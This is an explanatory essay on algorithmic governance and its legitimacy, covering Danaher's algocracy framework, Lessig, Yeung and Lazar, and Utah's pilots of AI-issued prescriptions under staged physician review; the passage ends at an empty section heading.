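# Algorithmic governance: how AI systems steer populations, and whether they can do so legitimately

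## Governance, regulation and legitimacy: the background

Algorithmic governance is the structuring or steering of human behaviour by computer algorithms. States and companies both do it, with very different degrees of force, and a person can encounter several examples in an ordinary day. A woman drives to work along a route that a navigation app has picked using live traffic data. At lunch she scrolls through a feed in which a ranking program has put a few dozen posts at the top and thousands of others too far down for her to ever reach. In the afternoon she asks a chatbot how to answer a difficult letter from her landlord and follows its advice. At home she finds that the benefits office has suspended her housing payment because a program compared her file with old fraud cases and flagged it.

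In each case a program takes in data about her, or about people like her, sorts it, and produces an output that makes one course of action easier or more likely than the others, or rules the others out. She can ignore the app and, with some effort, the feed, but not the benefits office.

An algorithm is a set of step-by-step instructions for turning an input into an output. That definition includes cake recipes, so the philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), limits the discussion to algorithms programmed into a computer. Programmers can write the rules themselves, for example that a claim is refused if the claimant's savings exceed a certain sum. In machine learning, they supply a learning procedure and a large set of examples, from which the computer derives its own rules. Danaher, Hogan and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic governance*, count the move from the first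 kind of algorithm ("top-down") to the second ("bottom-up") among the most important recent changes in the field, partly because it makes it harder to see how the resulting systems work.

A recommender system is a program that selects or orders items by predicting which ones a person will respond to. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, describe how YouTube and Facebook present content based on what a user and similar users have wanted before. The company chooses the objective function, the quantity the program has to maximise. For social media firms this is "engagement", meaning continued scrolling and watching; Amazon gives more weight to purchases. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is a machine-learning system that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer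 requests. It can steer people by advising and explaining as well as by ranking things.

### Markets, bureaucracies and code

"Governance" in this literature means much more than government. In a 2016 talk published by IEET, an institute for the ethics of emerging technology, Danaher defined a governance system as any system that structures, constrains or encourages different types of human behaviour, through means such as incentives, nudges and manipulation. He called his definition "wishy-washy", and it is vague enough that a staircase might satisfy it, but it is useful for comparing very different ways of controlling people.

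Danaher builds on a comparison by the sociologist A. Aneesh, who coined the word "algocracy" for rule by algorithm. Prices shape what people do in a market, rules and regulations in a bureaucracy, and computer code in an algocracy. Suppose a city wants fewer cars in its centre. It can charge drivers a toll and let them decide whether the trip is worth the money. It can forbid private cars on certain streets and fine those who disobey. Or it can arrange for navigation software to stop offering routes through the centre. Many drivers will then stay away without weighing a cost or obeying a rule, and some won't know that anyone wanted them to.

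Aneesh came to the idea by studying workers in India who did projects online for corporations in the United States. No bureaucracy exercised direct control across the continents, and his *Global Labor* (2009) argues that the software the workers used organised their labour instead. An earlier paper of his, which P2P Foundation's *Post-Industrial Decline in Bureaucratic Hierarchies* reproduces in long extracts, draws on about fifty formal interviews, and as many informal ones, with programmers and executives at some twenty firms in the two countries. Its clearest example is a bank teller who cannot type an address into the phone number field of an on-screen form. Nobody needs to explain the rule or punish anyone for breaking it, because the software makes breaking it impossible.

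That earlier paper contrasted code with bureaucracy ("the rule of office") and surveillance ("the rule of gaze"), but left out the market. The later scheme of prices, rules and code has no separate place for surveillance, which matters a little because most present-day systems monitor people as well as channel their behaviour.

Whether code makes a third kind of system is debatable. Danaher says the boundaries are imprecise and algorithmic systems can sit inside existing legal bureaucracies. In the benefits check, for example, a program produces the flag, but a statute creates the benefit and an office pays it. Farrell and Fourcade go further and treat algorithms as extensions of both older forms, because they put people into categories as a bureaucracy does and keep adjusting who gets what as a market does. The economist J. Bradford DeLong (2023) thinks governance by algorithms could be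 as large a change as the arrival of markets and bureaucracy, and a change for the worse.

The history of American credit, which Farrell and Fourcade recount, suggests that the hybrid can work differently from either of the forms it combines. Until the 1970s lenders routinely judged applicants by sex or race, or by stand-ins such as marital status and neighbourhood. When lenders refused loans to poor, mainly Black districts, the pattern was visible on a map, and residents could fight it together. After lawmakers banned discrimination by category, lenders turned to scoring each applicant's individual risk. Machine learning later added weaker signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. An applicant with a low score may not know who else shares her classification, and so may have nobody to protest with. Aneesh's three-way contrast is best read as a list of means of control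 that a real institution may combine.

### Regulation

Regulation is a narrower idea than governance. The legal scholar Julia Black (2014), in *Learning from Regulatory Disasters*, defines it as "the organised attempt to manage risks or behaviour" in order to achieve one or more publicly stated objectives. Because regulation is an attempt, it can fail and still be regulation. Black's cases include the 2010 explosion in New Zealand's Pike River mine, which killed 29 people. New Zealand had a regulatory system for mine safety at the time, but it was a bad one, with two mining inspectors for the whole country. Regulation also has a publicly stated purpose, although someone other than the state may state it.

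By this test the benefits check is regulation, because a public body is trying to reduce fraud and says so. The feed is a harder case. The company that runs it tries to manage behaviour in an organised way, but its working objective is engagement, which may not be the objective it announces to users. A market price fails the test because it influences what people do without anybody having set it for a purpose. A system can therefore govern without regulating, and this report keeps the two terms distinct.

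A second distinction is between governance *by* algorithms, the subject here, in which programs shape what people do, and governance *of* algorithms, in which legislators, courts and standards bodies set rules for the programs. Farrell and Fourcade mention a prominent example of the latter, the European Commission's proposal to put "high risk" algorithms, such as those for credit scoring, policing and public benefits, under human review. The European Union adopted its AI Act, based on that proposal, in 2024. The two kinds of governance overlap when a rule about a program changes how much power the program has over people. If the law requires a caseworker to check each fraud flag before the office stops a payment, the flag becomes, at least formally, advice to the caseworker.

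### Legitimacy

Philosophers discuss why anyone should accept what such a system does to them as a question of legitimacy. Danaher defines legitimacy as the property a coercive public decision procedure must have to exercise authority over people rightfully. This definition fits the benefits office directly, but it fits a company's feed less easily, because nobody has to open the feed and the police don't enforce it.

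Legitimacy is easy to confuse with legality, good results and public approval. The fraud program could have all three. Parliament might have authorised it by a valid statute, audits might show that it catches more fraud than caseworkers did and accuses fewer innocent people, and polls might find that most of the public considers it fair, which social scientists call perceived legitimacy. Yet when the woman whose payment has stopped asks why, neither the office nor the firm that built the program can tell her, and she has no hearing at which to dispute the flag. Someone could accept every point in the program's favour and still deny that the office is entitled to treat her this way, while another person could accept the same facts and think the complaint sentimental. Their disagreement is about legitimacy, and legal review, audits and polls cannot settle it.

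The gap between perceived and actual legitimacy also bears on Aneesh's argument. He starts from the German sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, which held that bureaucratic power relies on people accepting impersonal rules as valid. In the P2P Foundation's extracts, Aneesh claims that authority built into software does not need this acceptance, because the bank teller has no alternative to the prescribed route and so nothing to compare it with. If he is right, code can make people obey without anyone believing that it is rightful. His claim concerns what makes control work and gives no reason to think the control is justified. If anything, such control removes a warning sign, since people do not complain about a constraint they never notice.

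Philosophers disagree about what makes a procedure legitimate, and Danaher sorts their answers into three families. Instrumentalists consider a procedure more legitimate the better its outcomes are, such as less crime or greater well-being. Proceduralists doubt that anyone can know the ideal outcome in advance, so they look for virtues in the procedure itself, such as whether the people it affects can understand what is going on and contribute to the decision. Mixed theories consider both the outcomes and the virtues of the procedure.

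Danaher prefers a mixed theory for two reasons. First, the pure theories have unpleasant implications. If only outcomes mattered, a court could be justified in treating witnesses cruelly whenever cruelty produced more accurate verdicts. If only procedure mattered, a process that plainly led to bad decisions would be acceptable as long as it treated everyone with respect and let them take part. Second, the line between procedure and outcome is blurred. An instrumentalist can reply to the witness example by counting the witness's suffering as an outcome, and the dispute is then about how to classify the suffering. A mixed theory can take the suffering into account without classifying it as one or the other.

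The first reason is weaker than it looks. Danaher is not sure that any pure instrumentalists exist, and any who do can give the reply he anticipates, which is to count the suffering as a bad outcome. The second reason is stronger, but it raises a problem, because a mixed theory has to say how much accuracy is worth how much participation, and nothing in the theory settles that. The fraud program is a case of this. An instrumentalist will ask whether it pays the right people, and a proceduralist will ask whether claimants can follow and challenge it. If it pays the right people but claimants cannot follow and challenge it, someone with a mixed view still has to judge whether it is legitimate.

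### How the idea developed

People wanted to govern by calculation well before machine learning. Danaher and colleagues trace this wish to the bureaucratic state that Weber described, which divided official work into specialised tasks as a factory does, and to cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* discusses an early experiment, Project Cybersyn, a computer network that Salvador Allende's socialist government built in Chile under the British cybernetician Stafford Beer. Augusto Pinochet dismantled it after the coup of September 1973. Danaher and colleagues think that present systems differ from earlier ones mainly in degree: they are faster and larger in scale, and surveillance reaches further into daily life.

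The modern debate began in 1999 with *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, in which the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig treated software as a regulator of conduct alongside law. In 2006, Aneesh's *Virtual Migration* brought the word "algocracy" to a wider readership. Neither author proposed that governments should run this way.

Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, wrote *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation* for Code for America's *Beyond Transparency* (2013), a collection on open government data. He starts from things that already regulate themselves well, such as a car's fuel mixture, an autopilot or a spam filter, and finds the same elements in all of them: a clear understanding of the desired outcome, constant measurement, algorithms that adjust to new data, and periodic checks on whether the algorithms are working. He argues that government mostly lacks these. The American financial regulator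 had begun using models to flag hedge funds with suspiciously good returns, but each flag led to a long investigation, whereas Google quickly changes its rules for everybody when it discovers a new kind of spam. O'Reilly concludes that laws should set goals and rights, and that officials should constantly revise the detailed regulations, as programmers do with code.

O'Reilly's favourite example is the taxi. Ride services ask passengers to rate their drivers, then drop drivers with poor ratings, and he held that this protects customers better than any amount of government regulation. He supported this claim with users' experience but gave no measurements, even though his essay is about measurement. He conceded two dangers, that officials may use data for purposes other than the one they collected it for, and that a system that tracks drivers' speed also tracks where they go. To address them,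 he proposed strict limits on reuse and data that outsiders can audit.

The critic Evgeny Morozov argued in *The Real Privacy Problem* (2013), an essay in MIT Technology Review, that the growing analysis of personal data by firms and agencies put democracy at risk, and that privacy laws or payments for data would not be enough. He wanted the public to examine data-driven problem solving for its "occasionally antidemocratic character", and sometimes to accept more risk and inefficiency. A year later, he criticized O'Reilly by name in a New Yorker essay quoted in P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation*. He asked mockingly why anyone would pass a law against taxi drivers leaving sandwich wrappers on the back seat if a one-star rating would punish them. He thought O'Reilly's scheme shared Cybersyn's cybernetic principle but not its socialism. The Nation's *The Anti-Socialist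 Origins of Big Data* replied that he had left out a darker part of the Chilean story, in which Pinochet's dictatorship had its own need for computers.

The taxi example shows where O'Reilly and Morozov disagree. O'Reilly's case is instrumental and assumes that everyone already agrees on the outcome. That assumption is probably safe for clean back seats, but much less so for housing benefit, where someone must decide how many wrongly stopped payments to tolerate for each fraud caught. This is a political question that cannot be answered by measurement.

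Danaher took up Morozov's worry in a January 2014 piece for IEET and likened it to the philosopher David Estlund's argument about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. *The Threat of Algocracy* developed the comparison into a full argument two years later. Lessig had asked mainly who owns and controls the code, whereas Danaher asked what happens to public decisions when people cannot understand the systems that shape them. He set privacy aside. He also accepted much of what an optimist like O'Reilly would say, including that algorithmic systems can have many good qualities, but thought they could still threaten legitimacy.

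## What Danaher means by algorithmic governance

Danaher calls algorithmic governance "algocracy". In his 2016 definition, algorithms collect, collate and organise the data on which people in an institution usually base their decisions, and help to process that data and pass it on. In doing so, he writes, they structure and constrain how the people inside the system deal with one another, with the data and with the public.

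The last part of Danaher's definition matters most. A benefits office that keeps its files on a computer uses algorithms to organise data, but its caseworkers may work exactly as they did with paper. If a program ranks the files by suspected fraud and shows each caseworker the top twenty, it affects which claimants the office calls, even though a person still makes every decision. The definition covers this ranking program. It includes both fully automated systems and systems that people supervise, and it counts changes to the physical environment as well as changes in how information reaches people.

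Danaher is writing about a kind of system that already exists and is "more mundane" than computers seizing control of government and using it for their own ends. He thinks something like that takeover may be possible one day, but it is not his subject. He also uses "algocratic" neutrally, so calling a tax office algocratic is not in itself a criticism. People often use "bureaucracy" and "technocracy" as insults, but "democracy" has the same ending and mostly pleasant associations.

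The definition does not specify the sort of program involved, but Danaher is concerned with data mining, the search for patterns in very large data sets. An agency can mine data to describe the past, for example by searching financial records for old frauds, or to make predictions, for example about which offender is most likely to reoffend. Danaher distinguishes interpretable systems, whose reasons someone could put into ordinary language, from non-interpretable ones, which rely on factors too complex for that. He borrows his definition of data mining from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, and it requires the patterns to be "ultimately understandable". Taken literally, this would exclude the non-interpretable systems, which worry Danaher most. His definition of algocracy is unaffected, because it does not depend on Zarsky's.

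### Authority as well as structure

In his December 2016 talk, which IEET published, Danaher emphasized the idea of rule. The first half of "democracy" or "aristocracy" identifies who rules, and he wants "algocracy" to similarly capture the authority that people now give to coded systems. His examples are a credit-scoring program that denies someone a loan, a navigation app that tells a driver which way to go, and a predictive program that adds a name to a no-fly list.

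Structure and authority can occur separately. Aneesh's bank teller, who cannot type an address into the phone number field, works inside a tight structure but does not defer to anyone's judgment. A driver who follows her app down an unfamiliar lane defers to it completely, though she is free to turn round. The traveller on the no-fly list faces both structure and authority, because airline staff treat the list as authoritative and will not let her board, so "rule" describes her situation much better than the driver's.

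The comparison with democracy is also a little strained, because a people can vote for what it wants, whereas a credit-scoring program serves an aim that a lender chose. "Bureaucracy", rule by the office, is a closer comparison, since offices also carry out purposes that somebody else has set.

### The grid

The 2016 paper uses three categories from the debate about military drones to describe how much of a decision an algorithm has taken over. With a human *in the loop*, the machine acts only on a person's command. With a human *on the loop*, it acts by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, no one oversees the machine or can override it.

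Danaher applies these categories to tax enforcement. An in-the-loop program picks people to audit only when an official asks. An on-the-loop program constantly sorts through data and automatically issues recommendations, arrest warrants or court summonses, which human agents then choose whether to carry out. The second example could fit either category, depending on what happens if the official does nothing. An official who must approve a summons before it is served is in effect giving a command, and so is in the loop, while one who can stop a summons that would otherwise go out is on the loop. A busy official would probably let many more summonses through under the second arrangement.

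Danaher himself found the three categories too simple, because a person can be closely involved in one part of a decision and absent from another. In a 2015 post for IEET, and again in the talk, he divided decisions into four tasks: sensing (collecting data), processing (finding patterns in it and combining them with goals), acting (carrying out the plan) and learning (adjusting the earlier steps in light of the results). An institution can organise each task in one of four ways, which he numbers:

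1. humans do it by themselves;
2. humans and an algorithm share it;
3. an algorithm does it and humans supervise;
4. an algorithm does it alone.

Four digits in square brackets then describe a whole system. Danaher's running example is a tax agency that collects returns, selects people to audit, audits them and tries to do better the next year. Such an agency might change as follows when it automates.

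| Task | Before | Code | After | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Clerks open and file paper returns | 1 | Software takes in online returns and matches them with bank records | 4 |
| Processing | Inspectors read the returns and pick the odd ones | 1 | A program scores every return, and an official approves the audit list | 3 |
| Acting | Auditors examine the taxpayer's books and decide what she owes | 1 | Auditors do the same | 1 |
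| Learning | Managers revise the selection rules each year | 1 | The program updates its scoring from past audits, and analysts check the new version | 3 |

The office has gone from [1, 1, 1, 1] to [4, 3, 1, 3]. Four options for each of four tasks give 4⁴ = 256 possible systems. One of these, the office before automation, contains no algorithm. Danaher leaves out the domain of the decision, such as tax or planning, but says that anyone judging a system should specify the domain first.

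He also suggests marking each task as interpretable ("i") or non-interpretable ("ni"), which doubles the options per task to eight and gives 8⁴ = 4,096 types. But a task that humans do alone has no algorithm to interpret and needs no mark, so there are seven options per task and 7⁴ = 2,401 types. The mark is still useful. For example, if the tax program's scores come from hundreds of weak signals, its processing is 3ni, and the official who approves the audit list may have no basis for disagreeing with it.

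Danaher hoped that the codes would help researchers measure how algocratic a system is and spot a drift towards more automation. The codes can rank two systems if one scores at least as high as the other on every task, but not otherwise. In his own example, Danaher would be much more concerned about a [1, 3, 1, 3] system, where the algorithm takes over the analysis and the learning, than a [3, 1, 3, 1] system, where it takes over some of the drudgery. The digits add up to eight in both. A measure would need to give the tasks different weights, and the grid has none. By Danaher's rule of thumb, the automated tax office is the worrying kind of system, even though the taxpayer still deals with a human auditor.

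### Utah's prescribing pilot

The grid works less well for a real system whose supervision changes over time. Pharmacists may not dispense certain drugs without a prescription, so whoever issues prescriptions controls what patients can lawfully get. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that an AI from Nolla Health would write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. "Approves" is a little strong, because under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and the company, the state relaxes some of its rules for twelve months and expressly declines to endorse the technology.

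ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI uses images of the patient's face and structured clinical data to choose among preapproved skin treatments. It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne. For the first 100 patients, a licensed physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. In the third stage, a physician reviews a sample each week.

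In Danaher's code, sensing is a 4, because no clinician examines the patient. Learning is probably a 1, because the company may change its method only by a written amendment that the state also signs. The three stages concern processing and acting, which are both a 3 in the first stage because Danaher's example of supervision is a person who approves or disapproves a computer's analysis. They are still a 3 in the second stage, because he also uses that number wherever humans keep "some residual possibility of intervention". In the third stage, they are a 3 for patients in the weekly sample and, in effect, a 4 for everybody else.

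So the pilot can keep the code [4, 3, 3, 1] throughout, even though Utah changes the physician's role twice. The older three-way scheme, which the grid was meant to improve on, at least captures the first change, from a human in the loop to a human on the loop.

Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. When a clinician would disagree, the effect on the patient depends on the stage. In the first stage, she never receives the disputed cream. In the second, she may have used it for a day before a physician sees her case. In the third, no physician sees her case unless it falls into the sample. This may be acceptable for acne cream, but the same code would also describe an AI that prescribed something dangerous.

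Calling a system "supervised" therefore doesn't specify when the human looks, at how many cases, or what she can still undo. Utah's other pilots vary on these points. For Legion Health, whose AI handles prescription renewals, the Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician to check the first 250 requests in advance and agree with more than 98% of them. Physicians then check the next 1,000 afterwards, with a threshold of 99%, before the pilot moves to random monthly samples. The AI must also pass a patient to a human clinician if the patient asks or if it detects suicidality, though in the second case the handoff depends on the AI detecting the problem.

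In a third pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that every refill requires clinical reassessment by a licensed practitioner, and that patients who go without it may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was in its first phase, in which a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. This answered the objection only for that phase. In later phases, according to Drug Topics (2026), the AI will decide independently while a Doctronic physician remains listed as the prescriber. A researcher who classified the system from its paperwork would then wrongly record that a human makes the decisions.

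Danaher anticipated part of this. In the talk he conceded that the four tasks and four arrangements are not really discrete and that "shared" is vague, and in the 2015 post he called the method "relatively crude". He also saw that the grid reflects his own interest in participation and understanding, so it is little help in identifying biased data or harmful results. For example, a program that wrongly refuses every applicant from one district can have the same classification in the grid as a fair one.

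### Hard cases

Suppose clerks award housing using a points formula printed on paper, adding ten points for each child and five for each year on the waiting list. They are following an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but Danaher excludes them because he links the threat of algocracy to the data revolution. Danaher and colleagues later made the same distinction between a broad sense of "algorithmic", which covers any rule-following process, and a narrow sense, which covers automated computer systems.

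If the office now types its formula into a spreadsheet, it becomes algocratic, though every applicant's score stays the same. This looks arbitrary. Danaher can fairly say that a computer makes it easier to add more data and more complicated rules later, and that a clerk can notice an absurd result and complain. But when the office first switches, the formula is as easy to understand as it was on paper. The definition therefore includes systems that don't raise the problem that interests him, and the "interpretable" mark distinguishes them from the ones that do.

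Whether a map app counts as algorithmic governance depends on which of Danaher's definitions one uses. The 2015 post defines an algocratic procedure as any *public* decision procedure in which a computerised algorithm plays a role. A driver choosing her own way home is not making a public decision, so the app doesn't qualify. It does qualify under the wider definition in the talk, which requires only that code influence behaviour.

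A chatbot that someone asks how to vote is a harder case. Suppose a voter describes her views, the chatbot compares them with the candidates' programmes, and she votes as it suggests. Nobody has given the chatbot a public role, and she could have asked her brother instead. But an election is a public decision, and an algorithm has organised the information behind her vote. In the grid, processing scores 4 and acting scores 1, since she marks the ballot herself. Danaher distrusts this division of labour, in which the algorithm does the thinking and the human carries out the result. The grid doesn't record how many people ask the same chatbot, which probably matters most, since the comparison with a brother's advice no longer holds when ten million voters do so.

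The wide definition is too broad to support any conclusion about legitimacy. It covers even a spelling checker, which encourages some behaviour and discourages other behaviour. It does little harm as a way of marking out a field of study, provided that "governance" is used neutrally. But it misleads when the phrase "rule by algorithm" makes the map app sound more threatening than it is by associating it with the no-fly list. Danaher's argument about legitimacy avoids this problem because it covers only public decisions that can coerce people.

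### Rival definitions

Other scholars draw the boundary differently. The legal scholar Karen Yeung sorts such systems into eight forms, compared with Danaher's 256. The political scientists Gritsenko and Wood (2022), in a paper also called *Algorithmic governance*, define governance as the coordination of social interactions to solve collective problems, and limit themselves to matters that concern the general public. They then ask whether those who govern set the rules in advance or let them emerge, and how much continuing time and effort governing takes. Police patrols enforce a rule set in advance, but require a lot of continuing effort. A speed bump also enforces a rule set in advance, but needs hardly any attention once installed. Gritsenko and Wood call this second type "design-based governance", and suggest calling it algorithmic governance when software carries it out, as with automated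 speed cameras.

This excludes the spelling checker and the lone voter's chatbot, and it highlights how little effort governing takes once the software is running, which Danaher's grid misses. But Gritsenko and Wood also say that the subjects of design-based governance "do not know they are being governed", which is untrue of most drivers who pass a speed camera and of anyone who has driven over a speed bump. Danaher's definition covers systems whether or not their subjects know they are being governed.

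Gritsenko and Wood also quote a definition by Michael Latzer and Noemi Festic that covers the "intentional and unintentional steering effects" of systems that select information. Because it includes unintentional effects, the definition applies to a feed that makes its users angrier even when no one at the company wanted that.

Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019), in a paper also titled *Algorithmic governance*, use the concept to mean that digital technologies produce social order in a specific way. From short case studies of predictive policing and automated content moderation, they conclude that algorithmic governance is "multiple, contingent and contested". It takes different forms in different jurisdictions, and interests, power and resistance shape it. This is more a caution about classification grids than a competing definition. Two police forces could buy the same software and receive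 the same code in a grid, even if officers in one city ignored its predictions and residents in the other forced the police to drop the software.

### Barriers to legitimate algorithmic governance

In March 2016, Danaher and his colleagues brought fifteen people to a workshop in Galway, Ireland, to identify barriers to legitimate and effective algorithmic governance. The participants included lawyers, philosophers, computer scientists, geographers and a former elected official. They emailed their answers beforehand, and three coders sorted the resulting 57 ideas into twelve categories. Danaher and his colleagues published the results in 2017 as a research agenda.

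The first category was opacity, which the group thought was partly intrinsic to the systems and partly manufactured by people. Most of the other categories concern people and institutions. Programmers may know little law, politicians and civil servants may lack the mathematics or the skill to buy systems well, and lawyers may work with inflexible codes that leave no way to challenge a bad outcome. Bureaucracies are hard to follow even without software. The participants also named conflicts between commercial and public interests and between effective government and individual rights, a lack of ethical awareness, and weak protection of privacy and consent. They listed uncertainty about how technology develops, as well as naive enthusiasm and excessive pessimism about it. A thirteenth barrier was the difficulty of getting different disciplines to work together.

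The participants proposed research questions for each barrier, at least 48 in all. Their more inventive ideas included watching programmers at work over live video, staging mock trials to find gaps in the law, and using freedom of information requests to trace how one government system changed between its design and its use. One participant wanted an index of algorithmic transparency, modelled on Transparency International's indexes of political transparency.

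The list records which barriers a small group of experts considered important, but does not measure how common or serious each one is. Danaher and colleagues acknowledge that fourteen of the fifteen experts worked at academic institutions, and that the organisers chose people for their expertise without trying to represent the minorities whom biased systems may harm most. Several reviewers wanted more radical criticism of algorithmic governance, and Danaher and colleagues accepted that asking about legitimacy and effectiveness had given the workshop a mainstream liberal slant.

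## How governing by algorithm differs from governing by law

*Algocracy as Hypernudging* (Danaher, 2017) compares two ways a government can try to keep drunk drivers off the roads. It can set a legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood, have the police test drivers from time to time, and punish anyone over the limit. Or it can have an alcohol interlock installed in every car, so that the car won't start until the driver passes a breathalyser test.

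The legal limit is an example of command-and-control regulation, in which a regulator sets rules and usually attaches a penalty or reward to them. The interlock is design-based regulation, in which a regulator builds the wanted behaviour into a device or environment. Danaher takes both terms from Yeung.

Suppose a woman has drunk three glasses of wine when her son cuts his hand badly, and no ambulance can come for an hour. If only the law stops her from driving, she can take him to hospital anyway, and a police officer may let her go, a prosecutor may drop the case, or a court may excuse her. If her car has an alcohol interlock, the car won't start, so she commits no offence and none of them can exercise that discretion. But the interlock also stops a man who would have gambled on not meeting a patrol, and the legal limit works worst on drivers like him.

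Governing by design still involves commands. Most manufacturers won't fit interlocks to every car unless ordered to, and that order is an ordinary legal rule backed by a penalty. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, describe this as a change in who has to follow the rule. The regulator constrains many drivers indirectly by giving orders to a few companies.

### Lessig's claim that code regulates

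Software extends design-based regulation to places where nobody could install a physical device. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, lists four constraints on what people do. Law and social norms both rely on punishment after the event, by the state for law and by the community for norms. Markets constrain people through prices. The fourth constraint is architecture, the physical world as people find it, including what others have built. Walls, for example, limit snooping because people can't see through them. Lessig argues that code constrains people on the internet as architecture does in the physical world. A website that requires a password keeps out everyone who lacks one, without its owner having to forbid them to enter.

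Lessig uses "regulate" more loosely than Black does, since walls have no publicly stated objective, and much of what he describes is governance in the broader sense. But he was arguing against people who thought the internet was inherently impossible to regulate, and he answered that it has no fixed nature because people can change its design.

Lessig's later example of web shopping shows how much a design change can do. Early web servers could not tell that the person at the checkout was the same person who had just ordered a book. In 1995 the browser company Netscape introduced cookies, small pieces of data that let a server recognise a browser. As Lessig points out in *Law Regulating Code Regulating Law* (2003), cookies made it easier to sell things and also to track people, so users lost privacy without any change in the law.

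Code can also block what the law allows. American copyright law permits "fair use", such as printing a short extract from a book, so a novelist has no legal claim against a reader who photocopies three pages. But the maker of an e-book reader can disable printing. In 1998 Congress prohibited people from circumventing code that protects copyrighted content, while stating in the same act that fair use was unaffected. A reader therefore still had the right to fair use, but could break the law by circumventing the software that prevented it.

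In the magazine essay *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig concluded that somebody will write the code and choose the values in it whether or not governments intervene, so the only choice is whether the public has a say.

*Regulation by Software* accepts much of this framework but rejects the idea that software is a kind of physical architecture. There is a good case for separating them, because software can make an exception for an ambulance and its owner can change it from a desk. A speed bump jolts the ambulance as hard as any other vehicle, and the council needs a road crew to remove it.

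### Yeung's eight forms

An interlock is barely algorithmic, because it tests one breath against one number and keeps no wider record. *Algorithmic regulation* (Yeung, 2018) applies the term in its title to decision-making systems that continually collect data about a domain and compute knowledge from it to manage risk or alter behaviour. These systems also refine their own operation, or prompt someone else to refine it, in pursuit of a preset goal. The goal need not be public, so a social media feed that a company runs to maximise engagement fits this definition more easily than it fits Black's.

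Yeung divides regulation into three stages, with two design options at each. The standard of behaviour can be fixed or adaptive. Monitoring can rely on data about what has happened or on predictions. The system can change behaviour by acting automatically or by making a recommendation. These options combine into eight forms, and everyday systems can illustrate all of them.

| Standard | Monitoring | Response | Example |
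|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Past data | Automatic | A speed camera triggers a fine for anyone above a constant limit |
| Fixed | Past data | Recommendation | The camera sends its picture to an officer, who decides whether to fine |
| Fixed | Prediction | Automatic | A fraud program stops a benefit payment when a risk score passes a set threshold |
| Fixed | Prediction | Recommendation | The fraud program sends its flag to a caseworker |
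| Adaptive | Past data | Automatic | A motorway system varies the limit with traffic and fines drivers who exceed it |
| Adaptive | Past data | Recommendation | The motorway system varies the limit, and a sign advises speeding drivers to slow down |
| Adaptive | Prediction | Automatic | A ranking program predicts little interest in a post and drops it far down the feed |
| Adaptive | Prediction | Recommendation | The ranking program puts the posts it expects a user to like at the top of her feed |

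The feed appears twice in the table because it affects users and authors differently. It gives users suggestions, which they can scroll past, but it acts directly on the person whose post it buries. The fraud program would also move down the table if it adjusted its own threshold in response to new cases.

A speed camera that reports to an officer is close to ordinary law enforcement because the limit is known, the offence has already happened, and an official decides how to respond. In *Illustrations of Algorithmic Regulation*, Smuha (2024) still lists the speed traps of Flemish municipalities among the examples. A system moves further from ordinary law enforcement each time it adopts an adaptive standard, acts on a prediction or responds automatically, and a social media feed that ranks a post so low that few people see it does all three.

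Algorithmic regulation and design-based regulation therefore overlap but are not the same. The speed camera is algorithmic, but a driver can speed past it and pay the fine, so it mostly makes a command easier to enforce. Yeung counts ranking and recommending programs as design-based because they work like nudges, and she calls the personalised, constantly updated kind "hypernudges".

### Power from outside and power from within

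The philosopher Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, distinguishes two kinds of power by where they act. *Extrinsic* power sets outer limits within which people deal with one another directly. The law, for example, leaves two neighbours free to discuss what they like over the fence unless, say, one threatens the other. *Intermediary* power acts through the medium people use to deal with one another. If the neighbours talk only through an app, its designers decide whether they can send photographs, how long a message lasts and whether either of them sees what the other has posted. Adapting an image from John Dewey, Lazar compares extrinsic power to a river's banks and intermediary power to the bonds that hold its water molecules together.

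One of his examples is Horizon, a virtual world run by Meta, where users had groped one another's avatars. Meta could have banned this and punished offenders, but instead it gave each avatar a boundary that others cannot cross. Users can break this sort of rule only if the designers have left a way to do it.

Lazar concedes that intermediary power is old. Brokers, matchmakers and newspaper editors have it, and so does Iago, who ruins Othello's marriage by controlling what the couple believe about each other. Lazar calls their power *agential*. Such people can watch, learn and adjust, but each can manage only a few relationships at a time. Laws, customs and languages also shape relations from within, as when the law defines what a marriage is. Their power is *structural*. It reaches everybody, but it changes slowly and no single person controls it.

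He argues that algorithms combine the two. A feed reaches billions of people, as a language does, yet it responds to each of them from moment to moment, as Iago does. One person can also redirect a feed, which nobody could do to English. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, decided to change Facebook's News Feed so that politically polarising material would spread less.

Responsibility is easier to assign for a feed, which a company runs, than for a social structure that grew out of millions of uncoordinated choices, where people who object often can't say who ought to change it. Lazar thinks the company's power needs a justification, though he doesn't think it is wrong in itself. He also doesn't think the company controls everything that follows, since users resist and adapt.

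His argument covers less of government than it may seem to. He excludes programs that only help officials analyse cases, such as those that estimate a defendant's risk for a judge, because they don't carry communication between people. When an agency uses software to detect and penalise violations, he classes the power as extrinsic, so the speed camera and the fraud program work from outside, like the laws they help enforce. The combination of reach and adaptability is found mainly in feeds, search engines, marketplaces and chatbots, most of which companies own.

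### Text-driven and code-driven law

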